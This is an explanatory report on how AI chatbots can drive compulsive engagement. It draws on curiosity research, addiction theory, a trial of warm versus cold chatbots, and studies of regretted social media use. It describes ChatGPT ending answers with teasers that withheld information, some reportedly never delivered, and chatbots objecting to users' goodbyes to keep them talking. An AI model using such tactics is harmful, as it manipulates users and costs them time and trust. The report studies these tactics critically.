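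The defense is therefore most convincing for products whose results people can easily check and compare. A programmer can give the same task to two coding assistants and keep the one whose code works. The defense is less convincing for a companion app, where a user who leaves may lose a relationship they have built over months. A company could find out how much of its retention depends on this by letting a random group of users take their chat history and characters to a competitor and seeing how many leave.

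## When does curiosity benefit the user?

Whether curiosity benefits a user depends on what they learn by satisfying it and whether they would have had the question without someone deliberately prompting it. Curiosity leads students to ask good follow-up questions, but it also leads people to click on headlines for articles with no substance.

### Why small hints work

*The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) described curiosity as "cognitively induced deprivation." The information gap between what a person knows and what they want to know feels a bit like hunger. The person has to notice the gap first, because people are rarely bothered by the many things they don't know.

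A hint draws attention to a gap in what a person knows, and it usually creates more curiosity than it resolves.

A small hint can cause more curiosity than either silence or a nearly complete answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a haircut and has never wondered what stylists get wrong. On a made-up scale, they know 0 about that subject and want to know 0, so there is no gap between what they know and what they want to know. When the chatbot mentions that stylists often make one particular mistake, the user knows 1 but wants to know 10, and the gap is 9. Learning more would shrink it again.

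Loewenstein also observed that curiosity is intense, fades quickly, is associated with impulsiveness and tends to disappoint when satisfied. It may disappoint partly because the size of an information gap has little to do with how useful the answer is, and wishful thinking may also contribute. Li (2018) found that people preferred a mystery box to boxes whose known contents were average or even above average. Li argues that anticipation raises people's hopes, and predicts that they will be disappointed when they open the box.

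Uncertainty can also be pleasant. In an experiment described in *The pleasures of uncertainty* (Wilson, 2005), people unexpectedly received a dollar coin attached to a card, and their good mood lasted longer when the text on the card was hard to make sense of. Because they already had the dollar, the experiment is closer to a chatbot that answers a question in full and leaves the user something to wonder about than to one that withholds part of the answer.

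### Curiosity about unpleasant things

In *The Pandora Effect*, Hsee and Ruan (2016) tested whether people would satisfy their curiosity even when they expected to dislike the result. In the first study, 54 students waited for what they thought was the real experiment, beside ten pens supposedly left over from an earlier one. Some of the pens gave an electric shock when clicked. For one group, stickers showed which five pens would shock them. The other group saw identical stickers on all ten pens and knew only that some of the pens had batteries.

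According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, students who knew what each pen did clicked about three, while those who didn't clicked about five. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* notes that the second group also got more shocks.

A second study makes it less likely that the students were simply bored. This time each student had safe pens, pens that would shock and pens that might. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016) reports that students clicked the uncertain pens most, although some pens delivered about 60 volts. A bored student could have clicked the safe pens, and a thrill-seeker could have chosen the ones that were sure to shock.

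The third study most resembles a chatbot log. Students saw 48 buttons on a screen. A button marked "nails" played the sound of nails on a chalkboard, one marked "water" played running water, and one marked "?" was equally likely to play either. Students with mostly "?" buttons clicked about 39 times, compared with 28 for students with mostly labeled ones. A company that counted clicks would have concluded that the "?" buttons were about 40% better. But students with mostly "?" buttons were less happy afterward, and students who clicked more felt worse.

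In the last study, people online could click on obscured pictures to reveal insects such as cockroaches. When they first had to predict how they would feel about their choice, they clicked on fewer pictures and felt happier overall. Pausing to think seems to make people less likely to act on their curiosity, and chat interfaces do little to encourage such a pause.

These situations were artificial, because people had nothing else to do and the best available outcome was roughly neutral. Most chatbot answers are at least harmless. The studies show that curiosity can keep people clicking when it does them no good, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary life.

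Leaving a user's curiosity unsatisfied may have its own drawback. Wiggin, Reimann and Jain argue in *Curiosity Tempts Indulgence* that unsatisfied curiosity turns into a general desire for rewards. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *How Curiosity Makes You Crave*, people looked at blurred images, but only some then saw the clear versions. Those who didn't later ate 50% more chocolate. If the same happens in a chat, a user who never gets the promised answer might keep looking for something satisfying, perhaps by sending another message. Nobody appears to have tested this.

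### Curiosity and learning

Teachers have good reasons to encourage curiosity. In a review of the research, Kim calls it a powerful motivator for learning, creativity and well-being, because curious people persist in looking for information. Memory experiments support this. In a typical experiment, people rate how curious they are about the answers to trivia questions, then see the answers. Later they tend to remember more of the answers they were curious about. This could be partly because people are more curious about subjects they already know something about, which are also easier to remember.

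Curiosity can also benefit the user when the information has no practical use. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) credit Loewenstein with the idea that information is rewarding in itself. Someone who spends an evening asking a chatbot about octopuses has gained something even if they never use what they learned.

These findings differ from the shock-pen study mainly in what people learned by satisfying their curiosity. Someone who asks about octopuses learns about octopuses, whereas Hsee and Ruan's students learned whether a pen had a battery in it. The students may have been just as curious, so a developer can't use the strength of a response to judge how much the user benefited.

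### ChatGPT's teasers

In early March 2026, users complained that ChatGPT had started ending its answers with hints about information it had not given. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* quotes examples from a Reddit discussion on March 7. After answering a question about wolf cuts, a shaggy hairstyle, ChatGPT added that there was "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the cut. Another answer offered to reveal a "life changing hack." Some users said that the promised information did not exist or that ChatGPT never provided it. Within days, users were sharing instructions for turning the teasers off. OpenAI did not respond to MediaCat's questions.

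OpenAI soon acted on the problem. The March 16 entry in its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describes an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses," such as "You'll never believe…" The notes for a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, describe fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. The March entry does not explain where the teasers came from, how common they were or whether they made people reply more.

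The available evidence suggests that ChatGPT's habit of using teasers comes from its system prompt, meaning standing instructions like those xAI wrote for Ani. This is a simpler explanation than MediaCat's, which was that ChatGPT might have learned the habit because people in tests asked more follow-up questions after a teaser. Engagement training would be expected to work that way, and a teaser was the most effective farewell that De Freitas and colleagues tested. However, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a forum post from March 2026, reports tests of models without a system prompt. The author asked several GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?", a question that often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website, and got none in 450 attempts. Another 864 answers to varied questions, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, contained none either.

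On the website, the author still saw teasers on March 16 but could not produce any on March 17. The teasers also seemed to have appeared in several models at once and disappeared from all of them. A changed instruction would explain this better than training, which would require a separate run for each model. The author admits that the timeline is partly guesswork based on social media posts, and that training may have left the models with a tendency that the instruction happened to bring out. So the episode is not good evidence that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to withhold information.

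In the same tests, GPT-5.4 mini made plain offers of further help in 71% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.6 in 18% and Gemini 3 Flash in 6%. An offer to turn gardening advice into a weekly schedule invites a reply, as a teaser does, but the user knows what they would get and can decide whether they want it.

### Three checks

A user who asks what a number in their lab results means was already curious before turning to the chatbot. The wolf-cut teaser prompted curiosity by leaving out a sentence that ChatGPT could have included in its answer, assuming there was a mistake to describe. Three questions help to distinguish such cases: whether the answer was worth having once the user knew it, whether the chatbot could have given it earlier, and whether the user would have asked without the hint.

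| Example | Worth having? | Could have come earlier? | Would have asked anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks about a number in their lab results | Yes | Only if the chatbot had guessed the question | Yes |
| The chatbot hints at a mistake that ruins wolf cuts | Perhaps | Yes | Probably not |
| The chatbot says one of the user's medicines has a dangerous interaction, and offers to name it | Yes | Yes | No |
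| A tutoring chatbot holds back a solution so that the student can try first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No single check is enough. The medicine example passes the first check because the user badly needs the answer, but that need is also why the chatbot should have named the medicine at once. A developer who checked only whether users valued the answer would reward the chatbot for delaying it.

The second check has limits, as the tutor example shows. The tutor could have given the solution immediately, but the student learns more by trying. Similarly, a chatbot telling a detective story could reveal the culprit in the first line, but that would spoil the story. Delay is acceptable when it benefits the user, and preferably when the user has agreed to it.

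The third check would reject every warning that a user did not know to ask for, and such warnings are among the most useful things a chatbot can provide. But the chatbot can simply state them, so the user doesn't need to ask.

There is most clearly a problem when the chatbot could have given the information at once, the delay did nothing for the user, and the user would not otherwise have asked. The information may still be valuable, but the extra message isn't, because it only retrieves what the chatbot should already have provided.

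A developer can run the third check by deleting the hint from a random half of answers. Suppose 40 of every 100 users ask for more when they see the hint, and 10 of every 100 do when they don't. The hint then caused about 30 of the 40 requests, but a continuation label would count all 40 as successes. For the first check, the developer could reply "yes" to a sample of teasers and have people judge the responses. This would show whether users were right that some of the promised information did not exist.

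Clickbait raises the same problem, but most of what platforms have published about it concerns later use, not satisfaction. When Facebook turned off some of its quality measures, activity eventually fell, which is consistent with users being disappointed by what they clicked. But those measures targeted more than clickbait, and activity only indirectly reflects how people felt after clicking.

### When the chatbot asks the questions

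A chatbot can also encourage curiosity by asking a question instead of hinting at an answer. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) examined public collections of chatbot conversations and separated questions that invite thought, such as "What assumptions are you making?", from those that manage the task or keep the conversation going, such as "Would you like me to continue?" The first kind, which they call curiosity-oriented, made up only 17% to 28% of the questions, depending on the collection.

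Borah and colleagues paired each curiosity-oriented question with one that was not, from the same model family and on the same broad topic, and compared users' replies. A language model acting as judge found curiosity in more of the replies to curiosity-oriented questions. The difference was about 12 percentage points in the WildChat dataset, 10 in LMSYS and 14 in ShareGPT. These replies were also 3 to 11 words longer, but users were not consistently more likely to ask a question of their own.

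Some of this is unsurprising, since "What assumptions are you making?" calls for a longer reply than "What format should I use?" The users probably differed too, since even after the matching, those who received curiosity-oriented questions had already been writing longer and more inquiring messages. The association was strongest among users whose previous message showed the most inquiry, so the chatbot may often have been responding to existing curiosity.

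It is unclear whether curiosity-oriented questions have a lasting effect. Borah and colleagues followed users over five later messages. Users who had received such a question showed slightly less curiosity than the comparison group in the first three messages, the same amount in the fourth, and 1.4 percentage points more in the fifth. The researchers find the late rise encouraging, but every 95% confidence interval includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect. Even the immediate effect depends on the method. The main analysis found a clear increase in curiosity in the user's next reply, while the five-message analysis found a slight decrease in that same reply, using a different sample, a different judge model and a broader definition of curiosity.

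The researchers also ran a small study in which 50 people compared a direct answer, a routine question and a curiosity-oriented question as responses to the same message. In one example, a user was considering a new career but feared regretting it. The curiosity-oriented response asked what would be hardest to give up and what the user hoped to gain. Only the user knows the answers to those questions, so the chatbot is not withholding anything by asking them.

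Participants most often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the response that would make them curious or keep them talking, but they most often preferred the direct answer. The direct answer always came first on the screen, which may have helped it. Still, a developer who selected for further replies would probably have picked the response that fewer people wanted. Participants were more open to questions when the user wanted advice or help with creative work than when the user had asked for an explanation, which the chatbot could simply have given.

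## How can compulsion be told apart from enjoyment and habit?

In Borah and colleagues' small study, the response people most often expected to keep them talking was not the one they most often preferred. Similarly, after months of use, someone can keep returning to a chatbot they no longer enjoy much. In a log, their visits look the same as those of a person who enjoys every conversation, opens the app out of habit, or has decided that talking to it every day is worthwhile.

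### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure people take in an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together. Neuroscientists once thought that the brain chemical dopamine caused the pleasure of rewards. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the rat experiments that changed that view.

*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that both pleasure and appetite affect how much an animal eats. To measure a rat's pleasure separately, researchers put a sweet or bitter liquid directly into its mouth and watched its face. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. Because the rat doesn't have to approach or choose the food, its expression is a fairly pure sign of liking.

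Researchers destroyed 98% to 99% of the dopamine in some rats' brain areas involved in reward. These rats never voluntarily ate or drank, but they still licked their lips normally when they tasted something sweet, so they still liked sugar even though they didn't want it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food without any sign that they enjoyed it more.

Wanting can even be directed at something painful. In another experiment, researchers stimulated part of a rat's brain, the amygdala, whenever the rat encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Most rats avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept coming back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Hsee and Ruan's students also risked shocks, but they were curious about which pens would deliver them, whereas the rats already knew what the rod did.

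An engagement signal shows that the user approached the chatbot, which depends on wanting as well as liking, just as how much a rat eats does. To measure liking alone, a researcher could schedule the conversations and ask people how much they enjoyed each one.

In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, first published in 1993, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive in vulnerable people. Cues such as drug paraphernalia then trigger strong urges, sometimes years after the person has stopped using. Liking for the drug may decline or stay the same. In a ten-year study they cite, drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it remained high. If compulsive chatbot use works the same way, asking people whether they enjoy the chatbot would not reveal the compulsion.

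In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) disputes such a sharp division, arguing that the brain specifies each reward once, and that this explains both why an animal seeks the reward and how it feels on getting it. But Rolls agrees that learned responses to cues contribute to addiction. Robinson and Berridge developed their theory to explain drug addiction. They now think it also applies to some people with gambling and other behavioral addictions, whose brains respond unusually strongly to the relevant cues, but they do not discuss chatbots.

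### Habit, attachment and deliberate heavy use

A habit is an automatic response to a familiar situation. Robinson and Berridge retell a story by the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who once told a visitor that eating an apple helped him avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that he was smoking as he spoke. Finishing food had become a cue to light a cigarette, and he had lit one while his attention was elsewhere. Someone who opens a chatbot whenever they sit down on a bus may also be acting out of habit. If the icon moved to another screen, they might forget about the chatbot for days.

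Compulsion is better than habit at overcoming obstacles. People with drug addictions often find ingenious ways to get money and drugs, which an automatic routine could not do. A chatbot user might similarly reinstall a deleted app or open a second account to get around a limit. However, Robinson and Berridge argue that people may resist a compulsion many times, though few can resist it every time. A week away from an app is therefore weak evidence that someone's use is under control.

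Attachment can be strong without being compulsive. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, quotes De Freitas as saying that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. De Freitas and his colleagues analyzed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, from before and after major updates that changed the chatbots' behavior. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Many users described the old chatbot as gone. Their grief shows that they valued it, but not that they had wanted to use it less.

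A person can also choose heavy use with open eyes. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that even addictive behavior can follow from a consistent plan. In their model, past use builds up a stock that makes present use more rewarding. In simplified form, the stock changes from day to day as follows:

S(tomorrow) = (1 − d) × S(today) + c

Here S is the stock, c is today's use, and d is the share of the stock that fades each day. If d is 0.1, someone who chats for one hour a day eventually has a stock of 10. After a week without chatting, the stock is still about 4.8 (10 × 0.9⁷), so part of the pull remains.

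Becker and Murphy assumed that people know all this and take it into account. A user might realize that a companion chatbot will become harder to give up as it learns about their life, and decide that the companionship is worth it. They may find stopping unpleasant, and may not be especially happy while they continue. But in their own judgment they would be worse off without the chatbot, so their use is not compulsion.

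Researchers can test two implications of the theory. People who follow a consistent plan should have no interest in restricting their own future use, since they expect to use the product exactly as much as they want to. They should also start cutting down now if they learn that someone will pay them to use an app less next month, because a weaker habit will make the money easier to earn.

### Paying people to stop and letting them set limits

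In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran a randomized experiment that offered some people temporary payments to use social media less. They kept using it less after the payments ended, which suggests that social media is habit forming. This result alone is compatible with Becker and Murphy's theory, because a temporary reduction in use would shrink the stock of past use and weaken the desire to use it for a while.

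Allcott and colleagues also let people set limits on their future screen time. The limits reduced use substantially, although people who were happy with their phone use could have ignored them. This is hard to explain if everyone follows a consistent plan. Other evidence from the experiment suggests that people pay little attention to habit formation and are partly unaware of their own self-control problems, which also conflicts with that theory.

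The economists then fitted a mathematical model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They didn't observe this share directly, so the estimate depends on the model being roughly right. They couldn't have calculated it from the limits alone, because people who don't expect to overuse an app have no reason to set a limit.

*Digital addiction* (2026), the same economists' policy brief about the experiment, attributes about one-third of social media use to "digital addiction". The estimate is for use as a whole, and many people may each contribute a little, so it does not mean that a third of users are addicts. The brief also uses "addiction" in an economist's sense, a combination of habit formation and poor self-control, which is much broader than a medical diagnosis.

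The maker of a companion chatbot could run a similar experiment by offering a random half of its users a firm limit on their use next week. If many accepted and then chatted much less, that would be good evidence that some of their usual use was compulsive. Break reminders, like the ones OpenAI introduced for long sessions, are a weaker test because they arrive when the user is already absorbed in a conversation, and dismissing one takes no planning.

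### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on liking and wanting in chatbot users. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, and expressed interest in getting closer to the user. The coldest was formal and impersonal.

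The researchers created these versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it processed text. Adding the full vector made the model warmer, subtracting it made the model colder, and adding or subtracting half produced the two versions in between. The fifth version was the unmodified model. Steering has an advantage over written instructions because a user can't easily undo it by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

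In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK politics, and gave some of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered further questions about a month later.

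To measure liking, the researchers asked participants in the main trial to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was after every conversation. To measure wanting, they relied mainly on weekly responses to the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." The table compares the two warm versions of the chatbot with the two cold ones. Ratings are out of 100, and health measures are in standard deviations.

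| Measure | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 |

The differences in helpfulness and health are small enough to be due to chance. People who had only one conversation with a warm version were not detectably more interested in AI companionship a month later, so the effect on intentions probably requires repeated use.

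The warm versions lost 0.17 points of engagingness per session, while the cold ones gained 0.19. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a decline in the appeal of the warm versions, but more than half of the narrowing gap between them came from people getting used to a colder chatbot. The warm versions lost about 3 points out of 100 over the 19 sessions after the first, and people did not come to dislike them.

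The health results are more precise. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small differences between warm and cold chatbots. But everyone in this comparison used a chatbot for a month, so it does not show whether chatbots are good for people. Discussing emotional topics was slightly worse for emotional health than discussing politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. People who talked about their feelings every day for a month were no better off emotionally afterward than those in the single-conversation trial. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker evidence.

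Developers usually collect preferences in single sessions, when the warm versions have their largest advantage. A test on the first day would have overestimated how much people would favor them after a month. The version with half the steering vector was the most engaging, but it also produced the most attachment and the greatest demand for future companionship, while the warmest version put people off. Training on immediate ratings would therefore tend to select the level of warmth that makes people most attached. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already about halfway between the unmodified Llama and the version with half the steering vector.

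At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would soon shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took unpaid time, but 44% did it. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as after a single conversation, which fits with growing attachment. But the warm and cold versions did not differ detectably on average, and a goodbye can be just courtesy, as many of the replies to Jessie were.

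### Wanting more while liking less

Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals. For each participant, they estimated one trend line for liking, based on the daily ratings, and another for wanting, based on the weekly sadness ratings. They then sorted people by whether each line went up or down:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

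The researchers treat the 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. This pattern was more common with the warm versions. They express the difference as a number needed to harm, the number of people who would have to use a warm version instead of a cold one for one more person to show the pattern:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with warm versions − risk with cold versions)

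They report a number needed to harm of 23, or a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with their odds ratio, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm version showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those with a cold one. The number needed to harm is 11 when people who had emotional conversations with a warm version are compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. The implied rates are about 27% and 18%.

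The 23.0% figure is not a good estimate of how many people became dependent. Liking fell for 41.1% of participants and wanting rose for 68.2%. If the two trends had nothing to do with each other, chance alone would put

0.411 × 0.682 ≈ 28%

of people in the dependency group. The actual share was lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together. The largest group, 45.2%, grew in both, as one would expect of people who were simply enjoying themselves.

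The individual trends are also noisy. Each person's wanting trend is based on at most four answers to one question, and the headline figures count every rise or fall, however small. The average increase in sadness came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Someone who felt no sadness for three weeks and a little on the last day would have a rising trend.

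Sadness at parting measures wanting only indirectly. People feel sad at the end of a holiday without any compulsion to go on holiday, and these participants were also losing a paid routine that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. The classification may also miss compulsion, because Robinson and Berridge's theory does not require liking to fall. Some of the 45.2% may have started to want the chatbot much more while liking it only slightly more, and they would be classified as healthy.

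Random assignment protects the comparison between warm and cold versions from most of these problems, because noise and end-of-study sadness affected both groups. But the 4.3-point difference is uncertain. Kirk and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase in risk, and got a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, so the true difference could plausibly range from almost zero to almost nine points. The evidence for the combination of warmth and emotional conversation is stronger, with a one-sided p-value of 0.002.

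Even a real difference might not reflect stronger wanting. Engagingness fell slightly with the warm versions and rose with the cold ones, while wanting rose for most people with either. The difference in engagingness alone would put more users of the warm versions in the dependency group. Some of them may have found the chatbot's jokes less novel over time but still been sorry to lose it.

The researchers also could not observe compulsion directly, because they paid participants to come back every weekday and did not measure how often people would have returned on their own. The main measures did not cover whether anyone wished to use the chatbot less or regretted the time spent on it. The trial does show that a warm chatbot can increase people's attachment and their demand for more AI companionship without being more helpful or improving their mental health.

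### Can people be addicted to chatbots?

Some researchers think the language of addiction fits some chatbot use. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), UBC's account of research led by its doctoral student Karen Shen, reports that some people's chatbot use is becoming addictive and affecting their daily lives. Shen and colleagues analyzed 334 Reddit posts for six components of behavioral addiction. Such posts show what people struggle with, but not how common those struggles are. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) also favors an addiction framework, and suggests that chatbots may be unusually compelling because talking to them takes little effort and feels like being understood.

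Unpredictable rewards are a plausible mechanism for addiction as well. Robinson and Berridge describe research in which a cue that predicted a reward half the time attracted rats more strongly than one that predicted it every time. A chatbot's answers are similarly unpredictable, even when the user repeats a request. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) reports that Shen and colleagues argue this unpredictability makes addiction easier to develop. But people also enjoy unpredictable conversations with their friends, so unpredictability alone cannot establish addiction.

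Chatbot addiction has no official diagnosis, as *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) notes, and researchers often borrow criteria from gaming or internet use. Questionnaires based on these criteria can fail to distinguish emotional dependence from practical reliance. A programmer whose work stops when a coding assistant is unavailable might score highly on questions about needing AI but feel no urge to talk to it in the evening.

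The evidence is also mostly weak. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) assessed 22 empirical studies of reliance on chatbots, attachment to them and related problems, and rated only six as even moderately informative. Most of the research measured people just once, so a link between loneliness and heavier chatbot use could mean that chatbots made people lonely or that people who were already lonely turned to chatbots.

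A systematic review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026), likewise finds that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder. One study it covers followed 25 Replika users in Norway. Updates and technical faults caused users to grieve the lost bond, but also led them to abandon the relationship. People acting under a compulsion would be more likely to keep going back.

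If a user had resolved not to visit, the visit is poor evidence that they benefited, whether or not they have a disorder. Developers can therefore decide what to reward without settling this debate.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) proposes judging three things separately: how attached a person is, whether they can pause or adjust their use when something else matters more, and whether their sleep, responsibilities or relationships are suffering. By this standard, someone who grieves when their AI companion's personality changes can still be fine if they can put the companion aside for a friend's visit. Researchers have not yet established how much inflexibility should count as a problem or whether it predicts later harm.

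## What do people regret about their use, and how reliable is regret?

Researchers have measured regret among social media users, defining regretted use as use that a person later wishes had not happened. Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots did not measure regret.

Economists treat regret as a comparison between what a session was worth to the user (A) and what the best alternative would have been worth (B). The user has reason to regret the session when B is greater than A. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot is worth 3 on some scale. The user has no reason to regret it on a bus ride, when the alternative is staring out of the window (B = 1), but does on the night before an exam, when the alternative is sleep (B = 5). Kleinberg and colleagues use a similar comparison in their model of impulsive users. Asking users whether they enjoyed a session would measure only A, so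 regret could be a better guide to benefit.

### Asking now, tonight or years later

The quickest way to measure regret is to ask people as soon as they close the app. In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) did this for a week with 29 Android users, mostly students at a top Korean university. Software tracked which features they used in Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk. After some sessions, it displayed a timeline, and participants tapped the parts they regretted.

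The timeline disappeared after five minutes, so people answered while their memories were fresh, and the researchers could link each regret to a particular feature. But this method misses regret that comes later. Cho and colleagues point out that someone may enjoy a run of videos and regret it only hours afterwards, when an assignment is late.

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, followed 17 Android users in the United States for a week. When participants opened an app, their phone prompted them to give their reason for using it, then took a screenshot every five seconds. At 8 p.m. they received a reminder to look through the day's screenshots and rate their regret about each session from 1 to 7.

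The delay gives people time to notice the negative effects of a session, and the screenshots help them remember what they did. However, a bad evening could affect the ratings for a whole day. Participants could also pause the recording or delete screenshots, so some of their most private use may be missing. That would be a bigger problem in a study of companion chatbots, where many conversations are intimate.

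A survey question can cover years of use. Willison (2025) quotes a poll by Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who asked 1,006 people aged 18 to 27 whether they wished various products had never been invented. Of those asked, 47% said yes for TikTok and 50% for X, compared with fewer than 20% for YouTube and Netflix.

A survey like this can pick up harm that builds slowly, which a prompt after a session would miss. But it can't identify which sessions or features caused the harm, and this one did not really measure regretted use. Someone might wish that X had never been invented because of its effect on politics, without regretting any of the time they spent on it.

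### What people regretted

Participants in Cho and colleagues' study regretted at least part of 26.5% of the sessions they rated (1,079 of 4,069). They regretted 431 sessions entirely, about 11% of those rated, and 648 in part. These figures may not hold for participants' phone use in general, because the researchers deliberately sampled a mix of short and long sessions and ignored any under five seconds.

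Regret ranged from 18% of sessions on KakaoTalk to 42% on Instagram. Within Instagram, the median participant regretted 31% of visits to suggested posts, compared with 17% for posts from accounts they followed. The study found no clear difference of this kind on Facebook or YouTube. People seldom regretted sending messages.

Interviews helped explain the regrets. Some participants kept checking a feed with nothing new. Others opened KakaoTalk to answer a message and then swiped to the news tab beside it out of habit. Short videos led people to watch just one more, and one participant who meant to watch a single video before bed often stayed up late.

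In Guo and colleagues' study, participants most regretted opening an app with no specific goal. Opening one to browse social media came next, followed by entertainment and looking for information, which were about equal. They had less regret about opening an app to communicate, and the least about opening one to get things done. One participant said going on Facebook as a deliberate break felt fine, but going there to avoid a task did not.

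Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort 34,313 screenshots from five social media apps by activity, and its labels matched those of human coders about 79% of the time. People most regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended posts or comments, and least regretted those spent mainly on messages or searches. After the researchers accounted for the user's purpose, activity and time spent, the app no longer clearly predicted regret.

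For *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 1,445 social media sessions from 21 people, mostly undergraduates at one university. After a session, participants rated their regret and said whether they had spent more or less time than they intended. Regret correlated more strongly with this gap between intended and actual time (.48) than with the length of the session (.20). The gap therefore accounts for about 23% of the variation in regret (0.48²), and length for 4%.

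When the researchers put both measures into one statistical model, the estimated effect of length fell by half and the effect of the gap hardly changed. So people seem to regret a long session mainly when they did not mean to have one. By this evidence, session length is a poor sign of harm as well as of benefit.

Participants reported the gap and the regret on the same form, so someone who was annoyed with themselves about a session might decide afterwards that it had lasted longer than they planned. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people about their purpose at the start, before they could regret the session.

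The three studies together followed only 67 people, each for about a week. One person supplied 17% of the sessions in Ahmed and colleagues' study. Thousands of ratings from so few people can show when those people felt regret, but not how common regret is among users in general. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that students may be unusually quick to regret lost study time.

### Can a phone predict regret?

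If phone records could predict regret, a company could avoid regretted sessions without asking users anything. Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict regret using information from before each session. They used phone records (such as the time of day and the previous day's screen time) and readings from a cheap smartwatch (such as step counts). They counted a session as regretful if the participant rated their regret above their own median.

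The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that their model would rank a random regretted session above a random one that was not regretted. Guessing at random scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

| Data | People the model had learned from | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.732 | 0.536 |
| Phone and smartwatch | 0.740 | 0.555 |

For new people, the model did little better than guessing. Even among people it had learned from, it reached a score of 0.70, which the researchers treat as the minimum for practical use, for only five. The test was also easier than real use because it assigned each person's sessions to training or testing at random. The model could therefore learn from sessions later in the same day than the one it was predicting, which a real system could not do.

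A record of what happened during the session might predict regret better. But the strongest predictor in the study was the gap between intended and actual time, and phones don't normally record intended time.

### From feeds to conversations

These studies are about social media, and most of the regret in them is about feeds. Talking to a chatbot is more like messaging than scrolling, so people might regret it less. One of Guo and colleagues' participants almost never regretted contact with people she knew, because it felt meaningful. A companion chatbot might feel meaningful too, or it might feel like a poor substitute for a friend.

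Chatbot users also usually start with something to say, and starting with a purpose seems to reduce regret even when people drift from it. When Guo and colleagues' participants opened a social media app to communicate, more than 60% of the screenshots showed something else. But their average regret when they drifted was 3.02 out of 7, compared with 2.87 when they only communicated and 3.95 when they had set out to browse.

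Drifting may have a larger effect than these averages suggest, because the researchers counted a session as drifting if even one screenshot showed another activity. Still, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and then chats for ten minutes may have little to regret, because they got the recipe.

Goodbyes are a more worrying case. A user who says goodbye has announced an intention to stop. If the chatbot objects and the user stays, it has created a gap between intended and actual use, and the log, unusually, includes the intention. In De Freitas and colleagues' main experiment, the extra time averaged less than two minutes for every tactic, so users would probably feel only slight regret about any single goodbye unless it happened every night.

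People can fail to cut down on social media even when they know they are overusing it. Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 16 of their participants, and one said of their scrolling, "I had that awareness, but I didn't do anything about it." Others had dismissed time limits or reinstalled apps to get around them.

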